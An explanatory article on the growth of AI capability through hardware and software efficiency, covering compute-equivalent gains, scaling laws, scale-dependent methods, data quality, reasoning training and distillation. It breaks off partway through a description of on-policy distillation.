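# Software efficiency and hardware acquisition as two routes to rapid growth in AI capability

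## How computing power and software combine

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become more capable for two broad reasons: developers use more computing power, and they get more capability out of each unit of it. The added computing power comes mostly from hardware, as companies buy, build or rent chips and chip makers sell better ones. The efficiency gains come from software in a broad sense, including a model's design, the data it learns from and the code that runs it. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, the computing power behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Anson Ho, who reviewed the published estimates of software progress for Epoch AI in 2026, thinks that efficiency also improves several-fold each year, though with enormous error bars.

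### Operations, training and inference

Researchers count computing work, or "compute", in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Compute is an amount of work, whereas a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second.

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or word fragment, measures the error, and nudges the parameters in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Training compute is the number of FLOP that training takes. It depends on the number of chips, each chip's top speed, the share of that speed the run achieves (its utilisation), and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips, each with a top speed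 of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent utilisation.

Inference means running a trained model, as when it answers a user's question, and inference compute is the computing power this takes. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference every time somebody uses the model. The same chips can often do both jobs, and they can also run experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides the compute of the largest developers among research, training and inference. Extra inference compute can also partly substitute for training, since many models do better on hard problems when they write out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

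### From compute to capability

The case for treating compute as a driver of capability rests on an empirical regularity. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026), a review, traces it to work from 2020 which showed that a language model's loss (its average error in predicting text) falls predictably as the model, the dataset and the compute grow. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) gives the compute part in one line. With L for loss and F for training compute,

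L ∝ F^(−κ)

where κ is a small positive number. Each multiplication of compute by the same factor cuts the loss by the same percentage. If κ were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the loss by about 11 percent, and the next 11 percent would take ten times as much again.

Loss is a long way from what users care about. A model's loss falls smoothly, while its ability to solve a particular kind of problem can appear abruptly, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out. To get closer to capability itself, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, pooled the scores of 179 models on 38 standard tests. They gave each model a capability and each test a difficulty on one common scale, such that a model scores 50 percent on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. On this scale capability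 rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × log F + b

The slope k is how much capability rises as compute increases. The term b stands for the quality of the methods, since a model with a higher b reaches the same capability with less compute.

To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models that differed in little besides compute. They found three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, with an average k of 0.168. On their capability scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. At the average k, closing that gap with GPT-4's methods would take about 500 times GPT-4's training compute. The lowest k among the three families gives roughly 6,000 times, and the highest gives 190. The straight line looks reasonably solid, but the estimate of k does not, partly because it is based on only twelve models.

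### Software as a shift of the curve

On a graph with training compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, models built with the same methods lie along a rising line. A better method moves the line to the left, because each level of capability takes less compute. The size of this shift is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the new method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses "compute multiplier" for much the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes his example of a twofold multiplier that lets a company reach a certain score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million.

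Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out how to calculate the gain:

1. Train a model with compute C, without the new method, and record its performance.
2. Train a model with the same compute C, this time with the method, and record the better performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old approach would need to match that better performance.
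4. Divide C′ by C.

In practice, Davidson and colleagues had to rely on other people's results, which often gave only a lower bound on the gain. One example is Toolformer, a fairly small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had about 20 times its training compute, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, so the gain on those tests is at least 20. On general question answering, it beat a model with only about seven times its compute. A compute-equivalent gain applies only to a particular test, and Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of five on one benchmark may not be as useful overall as five times the training compute, which tends to improve performance on all kinds of tasks.

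The compute-equivalent gain of a method also depends on how much capability improves with more compute. In the equation from Ho and colleagues, a method that raises b by Δb has a gain of exp(Δb/k). When the slope k is small, adding compute improves capability little, so even a modest improvement from the method counts as a very large gain.

### Multiplying the two

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over the methods of a reference year. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) developed the idea by asking how many operations it would take to scale up 2012 models until they matched those of 2018, using more data, more parameters and some tuning but "nothing more clever than that". Over those years, the raw compute used in the largest experiments grew 300,000-fold and efficiency at recognising images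 improved 25-fold, so they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold, a figure they called speculative.

For example, if a developer quadruples its number of chips and adopts methods that are three times as efficient, its effective compute grows by a factor of 12. It performs four times as many operations, and each does the work that three did before.

If the twelvefold rise is measured in units of the original compute, the share due to hardware depends on whether the chips or the software came first. If the chips come first, they add three units (from 1 to 4) and the software then adds eight (from 4 to 12). If the software comes first, it adds two units and the chips add nine. Logarithms remove this problem because they turn multiplication into addition. The hardware factor of 4 is two doublings and the software factor of 3 is about 1.6, which makes 3.6 doublings in all.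 Measured this way, hardware accounts for 56 percent of the rise and software for 44 percent, whichever came first.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that effective compute in language models has grown by a factor of about 22 billion since 2014. Physical compute contributed a factor of around one million, and software contributed the remaining factor of 22,000. Because these factors multiply, their contributions can be compared using logarithms, which attribute a little under 60 percent of the growth to physical compute and the rest to software. Comparing the raw factors would make software's contribution look trivial.

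Effective compute is a rough measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that it is defined only relative to a chosen model and test, which makes it harder to measure than a plain count of operations. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the concept but notes that it leaves out a good deal. For instance, some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips cannot always replace faster chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) documents that some methods also help more in large runs than in small ones, so the size of the gain depends on the scale at which it is measured. In a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), the same year of research yields a gain of about 3.3 at the new model's scale and 2.5 at the old one's.

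### What belongs to each route

| Route | Source of the gain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Architecture | Replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use |
| Software | Data | Filtering web text, or paying experts to write examples |
| Software | Post-training | Teaching a model, after its main training run, to follow instructions or use a web browser |
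| Software | Distillation | Training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one |
| Software | Inference methods | Generating many answers and choosing the best |
| Software | Code | Rewriting low-level routines so that chips spend less time idle |
| Hardware | More chips | Buying processors and building data centres for them |
| Hardware | Better chips | Moving to a generation with more operations per second or per dollar |
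| Hardware | Longer use | Running the same cluster for six months instead of three |
| Hardware | Rented or reassigned capacity | Leasing from a cloud company, or moving chips from serving customers to training |

A company can acquire more hardware even if no one makes new chips. The leading AI companies use much less than all of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI raises the possibility that OpenAI and Anthropic will absorb much of the rest.

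Inference methods are hard to classify purely as software improvements, because many of them work by using more computing power. In one technique that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, a second program, called a verifier, rates 100 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and submits the best. The technique had a compute-equivalent gain above 26, but each answer took about 200 times as much computing power.

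Other advances also blur the line between hardware and software. Chip makers have tailored recent processors to Transformers, and part of the benefit doesn't appear in the advertised number of operations per second. Low-precision arithmetic depends on both hardware and software, because chips run faster on numbers with fewer digits, but developers have to find training methods that tolerate the rounding. Pilz and colleagues therefore use a single measure, performance per dollar, which covers advances that depend on both. Raw operation counts can also miss much of what chips deliver in use. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares 4.6-fold growth in capacity for running AI agents with only 2.6-fold growth in compute capacity.

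Estimates that combine hardware and software gains can count the same gain twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a company that runs its chips at 60 percent utilisation, buys more of them, and sees utilisation drop to 40 percent because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then raise utilisation back to 60 percent, which they can fairly call a 1.5-fold improvement in software. But an outsider who credits the company with all its new chips at 60 percent utilisation, and then multiplies by 1.5 for better software, counts that improvement twice. Using one measure of compute throughout avoids this error. Better utilisation is a software gain if compute means the chips' advertised speed multiplied by running time, but it is already in the compute figure if compute means operations actually performed. Hernandez and Brown counted operations, so their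 efficiency estimate leaves out better utilisation, faster code and lower precision.

### Cheaper models and stronger models

When it becomes cheaper to reach a given level of performance, a developer can either spend less for the same performance or train a better model for the same money. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. They illustrate the access effect with an image classifier that scores 93 percent on a standard test, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware. The performance effect is the improvement in the model that $1,000 could train over the same period.

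Progress can be measured in two ways. Catch-up progress is how much the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached falls over time. Frontier progress is how much the best capability of any model rises over time, and both hardware and software contribute to it.

On a simple graph with parallel lines, the software part of frontier progress and catch-up progress are the same shift measured in two ways, but in practice they differ. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to reproduce what a strong model does, but the strong model has to exist first, so the technique speeds up catch-up much more than it moves the frontier. Catch-up figures can also understate progress. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 it took 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012. That figure leaves out whatever compute AlexNet had saved over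 earlier methods. They argue that the first arrival of a capability may represent an efficiency gain of 100 times or more, but the actual gain is unknown because nobody trained the older methods at that scale.

A more efficient model is also a poor substitute for a more capable one in some uses. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* analyzes automated AI research and distinguishes improvements that let AI systems do more kinds of research task from those that increase output per unit of compute on tasks they already do. In its analysis, progress on a fixed stock of chips keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other.

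### Why the difference between the routes matters

Two developers can reach the same effective compute, one with more chips and the other with better methods, but the consequences for the rest of the world differ, partly because the two routes take different amounts of time. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, while a new method can be used in the next training run on chips that are already installed. Post-training is faster still, because the extra training typically uses less than 1 percent of the original run's compute in the cases that Davidson and colleagues studied. However, finding a new method may take years of research and many experiments.

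Large hardware is also hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates from outside that the biggest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A better training method leaves no comparable physical evidence. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the problem this creates for governments that want to restrain dangerous AI by monitoring large training runs. As methods improve, the same capability takes less compute, so a run that once exceeded the legal threshold falls below it, and regulators have to keep lowering the threshold. Eventually the run fits on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, controls based on compute would stop working.

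The two routes are also open to different groups. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, which few organisations can spend on one model. Many more can afford to improve an existing model if they have access to it. Large developers still have an advantage over small ones, because they can apply the same improvements to far more chips and may keep their own discoveries secret. Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to keep reaching new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, unless performance in some field hits a ceiling and lets the others catch up.

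## Better training methods and data

Some training methods are scale-dependent, meaning their compute-equivalent gain changes with the size of the run. If most software gains come from methods that save more compute in larger runs, part of the apparent progress in software has depended on companies acquiring more hardware.

The most detailed attempt to find out is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT published in November 2025. They looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They trained small models with older and newer methods and compared how much compute each needed.

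### From the LSTM to the Transformer

Before 2017, the standard design for language models was the LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM processes text one word at a time and updates a fixed-size summary at each step. A name from the first line of a paragraph can affect the last line only if the summary still holds it. A Transformer keeps a separate representation of every word in the passage. At each position, it calculates how relevant each earlier word is and draws information directly from the relevant ones, which is called attention. It can also process all the positions in a training passage at once, although this mainly shortens training time rather than reducing the number of operations.

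Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs with 1.6 million to 11 million parameters to Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million, tuning the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) for both. They fitted a line relating loss to compute for each design, and the Transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased. To reach a loss of 5.3, the Transformer needed about 10¹⁵ FLOP and the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much. To reach a loss of 4.4, the Transformer needed about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and the LSTM needed 26 times as much.

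Between those two points, the Transformer's advantage grew about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, it would pass 10,000-fold by 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the paper's figure for the compute frontier in 2025. That figure comes from a trend line through many notable models, and the largest runs used far more compute.

### Rebalancing model size and data

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training run. The loss is approximately

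L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable, and A and B are constants. A larger model shrinks the second term and more data shrinks the third, so a developer who spends nearly everything on one of them leaves the other holding up the loss.

An influential 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan made this mistake. It recommended increasing parameters in proportion to C^0.73 and data in proportion to C^0.27, where C is compute. Under this rule, a developer with 100 times the compute would train a model 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that the two should grow about equally, so a developer with 100 times the compute should use about ten times the parameters and ten times the text. Later work traced Kaplan's error to several causes,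 including the small size of the models in the original experiments.

The correction yields larger gains in larger runs. The two rules perform about equally at 10²⁰ FLOP, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and a nearly tenfold gain at 2 × 10²³. They derived these numbers from the loss formula, assuming the Chinchilla version is correct, and did not train models to check them. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the mistake lasted two years because it did little harm until runs became huge and because finding it required many expensive runs.

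### Small improvements that don't multiply

Researchers have also replaced many smaller parts of the Transformer since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues tested these changes with ablations, in which they put an older component back into a modern model and measured how much extra compute the model needed to reach the same loss. On a model with 3.6 million parameters, a newer activation function (the formula that determines how strongly each unit in the network responds) had a compute-equivalent gain of 1.17, and a newer way of representing word order had a gain of 1.44. Moving normalization, the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range, from after each block of calculations to before it had a gain of 1.87. Newer learning-rate schedules gained less than 5 percent.

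If such gains were independent, they would multiply. Multiplying the separate measurements for four changes gives a combined gain of 3.43 times, but a "retro" Transformer with all four older parts needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. This is probably because designers fit the parts to one another, so an old part does worse in a modern model than in a model from its own time. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because fitting lines across many runs gives 1.33, while comparing individual training curves gives 2.7.

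The retro and modern Transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so these small gains seem to stay constant as training runs grow. The papers that introduced the improvements also tended to report much larger gains than later comparisons found, which is another reason not to multiply published figures.

### Progress at the frontier and at fixed compute

At the paper's compute frontier, the total gain by 2025 is about 21,400-fold, the product of three factors: 846 from the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer (scaled by Kaplan's rule), nearly 10 from the Chinchilla correction, and about 2.6 from everything else. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and Chinchilla together account for 91 percent of the gain. The same method gives a 6,930-fold gain for 2012 to 2023, about a third of the earlier estimate of 22,000.

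The result is very different for a developer whose compute never grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the gain at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP at only 155. Forethought takes both gains to cover the eight years, or 96 months, from 2017 to 2025, which gives the following doubling times:

- **Along the frontier:** 21,400 is about 14.4 doublings, so efficiency doubled every 6.7 months.
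- **At 10¹⁸ FLOP:** 155 is about 7.3 doublings, so efficiency doubled every 13.2 months.

The second doubling time is less certain than the first. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) spreads the same 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023, which makes the doubling time about 18 months. The original paper's discussion mentions only a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP. By all of these estimates, progress at fixed compute was much slower, and most of it came from the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer.

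The measured rate of software progress also depends on the baseline, and it can be high even when nobody has invented anything. Suppose a company trains the same kind of modern Transformer every year and increases only the amount of compute. Its methods haven't improved since the previous year, but they appear to become 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute.

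### How far to trust the extrapolation

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho objects that the paper extrapolates "heroically". The Transformer runs used less than about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM runs less than 10¹⁷, but the main result is for 10²³ FLOP. Extrapolating that far greatly magnifies small errors. For example, if the Transformer's advantage doubled with each tenfold increase in compute, instead of growing 2.6-fold, it would reach only about 2,000 at the 2025 frontier.

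The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and hardly any time learning to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, reduced one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They acknowledge that better settings at larger sizes could narrow the gap. Earlier evidence on whether architecture changes the slope is mixed. They cite a study of translation models that found little difference between designs, including LSTM-Transformer hybrids, and a study of speech models in which Transformers improved faster with compute.

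The NanoGPT speedrun provides some independent support for slow progress at a fixed scale. It is a public contest to train a model about the size of GPT-2 Small to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The data and the model size stay the same, so gains from scaling up can't contribute. Gundlach estimates that efficiency at this scale has improved about 1.6-fold a year, almost exactly the rate implied by a 155-fold gain over 11 years. He calls the match suspiciously close, and it is less close for 2019 to 2023, when the paper's experiments imply a 2.85-fold gain but the speedrun's rate implies a 6.77-fold gain. Some speedrun tricks work only in that contest, but Gundlach thinks the paper probably missed some real improvements as well.

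The case that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular total. The paper also includes no experiments on training data, relying on other people's estimates, and doesn't cover post-training, though both are large sources of progress.

### Mixture-of-experts

An ordinary, or "dense", Transformer uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits parts of the network into many blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have many more parameters without performing more operations per token.

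Gundlach and colleagues treated this as a fixed twofold gain, based on earlier papers, and left its behaviour at larger scales to future work. Twofold is probably too low. Forethought cites two scaling studies, one estimating a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain rises with compute. If it does, the gain counts as scale-dependent, and scale-dependent methods account for about 97 percent of Gundlach and colleagues' total in logarithms, even if the gain stays at twofold.

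The gain also depends on what share of its experts the model uses at a time. A reader's comment under *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the MIT team's LessWrong forum post about the paper, cites a study in which the gain was about threefold when one-eighth of the model was active and about sixfold when one thirty-second was. These models needed three and six times as much text per active parameter, respectively, as a dense model. Comparisons that train sparse and dense models on the same amount of text would therefore understate the gain.

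According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, took about 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. Mixture-of-experts explains only part of this elevenfold difference, since DeepSeek also used a more compact form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic.

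### Byrnes's accounting

In the February 2026 revision of his post, Byrnes reviews the known improvements one by one. He accepts that the Transformer mattered enormously and treats the Chinchilla correction as fixing a single bad setting. For everything else in the core learning algorithm since 2018, he allows a factor of 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for the small tweaks the MIT team tested, and another 2 for tricks the team left out. Multiplied together, these come to less than 10, or about 30 percent a year.

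He then checks whether such a low figure can explain a large fall in cost. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests with a model called nanochat, which cost $73 to train. That is a fall of about 600-fold. Byrnes suggests a possible breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
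|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Code tuned to the hardware and training setup | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |
| **Product** | **600** |

This shows that his account is possible, but he chose the factors to fit the total. Byrnes also says that he has no experience training language models, and he takes much of his evidence from the MIT paper, so his accounting doesn't independently confirm that paper's findings. His accounting is mainly useful because it separates kinds of progress that a single efficiency figure combines. Some advances, such as those that let a model handle very long documents, clearly matter, but he can't put a number on them. In his nanochat estimate, data contributes more than the learning algorithm does.

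### Better data

Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. His main example is Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3's training included huge numbers of artificial mathematics problems, programming exercises and multiple-choice questions. A model learns more about a task from each token of text that closely resembles it, so it can learn the task with fewer operations.

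Beren admits that he offers little detailed evidence, but he proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data to see which change matters more. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports such an experiment. It combined model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because losses on different datasets aren't comparable, it scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for newer model recipes.

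These gains don't simply multiply either. Their product is about 44, but the annual rate reported for changing both together, 1.57, compounds to only about 15 over six years. The result also depends on the tests. The Pile, a varied dataset that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older web text, probably because little of that material helps with questions about everyday English prose. The ranking might well have been different on programming tests.

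Gundlach thinks better data quality alone brought a gain of perhaps 2 to 4 times over a similar period. He attributes part of the apparent gain to how developers used their data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 many times over on the same small collection of text, whereas modern replications go through a much larger one once.

**Filtering.** Most of the public datasets in the experiment are selections from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Developers filter it with simple rules, such as removing pages full of repeated lines, and with programs that score each page for quality. One widely used filtered dataset, DCLM-Baseline, keeps about 2 percent of the text. This makes sense for a small training run, which would use only a fraction of the archive anyway and can be limited to the best pages.

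In large runs, the advantage of filtering can reverse. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample from Common Crawl and trained models of different sizes on each for different lengths of time. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute, but with enough compute it gave the best results for models of 330 million parameters or more. A long run uses up the filtered text and has to repeat it, with less benefit each time, while the rejected pages still contain something new. Large models even benefited from additional pages whose words had been shuffled.

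The gain from filtering thus shrinks as compute grows. Mohri and colleagues predict that, for the full archive, the unfiltered text could outperform one standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP, at least a thousand times the compute of today's largest runs. Filtering probably still helps at the frontier, though less than small experiments suggest.

**Synthetic and expert data.** Developers also create text that the web doesn't contain. They pay doctors, programmers and other specialists to write problems with worked solutions, and they have AI models write synthetic training examples, which overlaps with distillation when a stronger model writes them for a weaker one. Beren puts the revenue of two leading data suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each, most of it apparently from AI companies. This spending is good evidence that developers find such data valuable, but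 it doesn't show how much compute the data saves. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* left synthetic and expert data out of its experiment, so it may understate data's contribution at the leading companies.

Training a model on material that resembles a test can also raise its score on that test more than its general ability. Beren compares this to a child brought up to pass a particular exam. In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho finds the case for synthetic data the strongest part of Beren's argument, but notes that some studies still found very rapid progress after trying to exclude synthetic data and distilled models.

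The data and Transformer explanations conflict less than they seem. The MIT team started from the LSTM and measured loss on the same dataset, so its experiments could show the Transformer's advantage but not the benefit of better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* uses small runs and starts its comparison in 2019, when the Transformer was already standard. The Transformer probably contributed most over the whole period at the frontier, but since 2019 data has probably contributed more than changes to the model, at least in small runs.

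### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Both explanations mainly concern pre-training, a model's main training run. Since late 2024, much of the improvement has come from a later stage, in which developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train models to reason. The model attempts a problem many times, writing out its reasoning and an answer each time. A program then checks the answers, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running the model's code. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely.

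Ho and Arden Berg estimate that early reasoning models had a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 on science and mathematics tests, as reported by Epoch AI. The estimate covers only training compute, and the models' long chains of reasoning increase inference compute.

This method probably depends on scale as well, because it needs some successes to reinforce. A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts will produce about ten successes in a batch of 100, but one that solves it once in 10,000 will almost certainly produce none and learn nothing. Forethought finds it likely that the gains from such training grow with scale, and notes reports that small models stop improving much earlier. But nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute. The effect of reasoning training is hard to isolate because it comes after many other stages, and there is no agreed way to measure how well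 the skills carry over to unfamiliar problems.

GPT-5 shows how this stage can change the mix of inputs. OpenAI released it in August 2025, about five months after GPT-4.5, and outside estimates suggest that it took less training compute, even though it was more capable. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, says in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. It attributes 18 months of OpenAI's gains to post-training and larger amounts of reinforcement learning. Pre-training methods whose advantage grows with scale can't explain an improvement that came without a larger pre-training run. Better data may explain part of the improvement, since reinforcement learning needs large collections of problems, automatic checkers and simulated websites for models to practise on.

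This way of saving compute has a limit. When reinforcement learning takes 1 percent of a model's training compute, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total by only 9 percent. Once it takes half, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large, and further progress by this route again requires much more hardware. SemiAnalysis also reports that OpenAI has since fixed the problems that had held back its pre-training, so it can scale up both stages.

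## Distillation: training a model on another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can pick up skills that the teacher gained through reinforcement learning, using far less compute than the teacher needed. How efficient this looks depends heavily on whether one counts the compute used to train the teacher.

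### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A neural network calculates a raw score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. In a language model, the possible answers are all the tokens that could come next. Ordinary training uses only the correct answer. A teacher's probabilities are more informative because they also show how plausible each wrong answer is. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a network that is given a photo of a BMW and assigns "garbage truck" a tiny probability that is still many times higher than the probability of "carrot".

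A confident teacher's probabilities for wrong answers are so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and his co-authors therefore divide the scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them. With z for a score, the probability of answer i is

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the teacher's scores are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 99.75, 0.25 and 0.005 percent. At a temperature of 5, they are 70, 21 and 9 percent, so the student gets a much clearer signal about the wrong answers.

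In training, the developer runs both models on the same example at the same high temperature and adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this loss:

loss = w × T² × H(p, q) + (1 − w) × H(y, q₁)

H is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. The first term compares the teacher's softened probabilities p with the student's, q. The second compares the correct answer y with the student's probabilities at a temperature of 1, written q₁. The weight w sets the balance between the two terms, and Hinton and colleagues got the best results with most of the weight on the first. The factor T² compensates for the higher temperature, which weakens the first term's effect on the parameters by about that much. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

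"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" describes a test in which a large network for reading handwritten digits made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it also learned to match the large one's softened probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected its resulting bias against 3s, it still recognised 98.6 percent of those in the test. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for other digits.

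The best-known early example in language models is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's BERT. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, removed half of BERT's layers. DistilBERT had 40 percent fewer parameters, ran 60 percent faster and kept 97 percent of BERT's average score on nine language tests. Training took eight graphics chips (GPUs) about 90 hours, which Epoch AI estimates at 3 percent of BERT's training compute. The loss was uneven, however, and on one test of whether a sentence follows from another, the score fell from 69.3 to 59.9.

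DistilBERT also started with a copy of every second layer of BERT. When Sanh and colleagues started from random parameters instead, the average score fell by 3.7 points, more than when they dropped any single part of the loss. Outsiders who can see only a model's outputs can't copy its layers.

### Training on generated text

Companies that sell access to a model generally don't reveal its full probabilities, but a customer can still collect the text it writes and train a student to predict that text token by token. Most people now call this distillation, though it isn't distillation in the original sense. The text carries much the same information as the probabilities, in a noisier form, because a teacher that gives a word a probability of 70 percent will produce that word in about 70 of 100 samples.

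Much of the work is choosing prompts and discarding bad answers. For the first stage of training its flagship reasoning model, Alibaba's Qwen team had an earlier model, QwQ-32B, write several solutions to each problem. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team threw out solutions that had wrong answers, were repetitive or seemed to reach the answer by guessing.

DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to write about 800,000 examples, or around 4 billion tokens, and trained several smaller models on them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results on two mathematics tests (AIME, a hard competition for American school students, and the easier MATH) and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science:

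| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student keeps 95 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 69 percent on GPQA. The smallest student does little better on GPQA than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Epoch AI says these students learned from R1's full probabilities, but Hugging Face's survey *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) says they learned from its text alone. The survey seems more likely to be right, given the 800,000 written examples. If so, text was enough for most of these gains.

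A student trained on a teacher's text learns only from situations the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has no examples of how to recover, and further mistakes follow. This problem gets worse as answers get longer. The student can also pick up the teacher's confident style without its accuracy.

### Grading the student's own attempts

In on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher grades. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from an American AI company, gives the procedure:

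1. The student attempts a problem, and the program records the probability the student gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and calculates the probability it would have given to each of those tokens.
3. Each token's reward is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with high rewards more likely and tokens with low rewards less likely.

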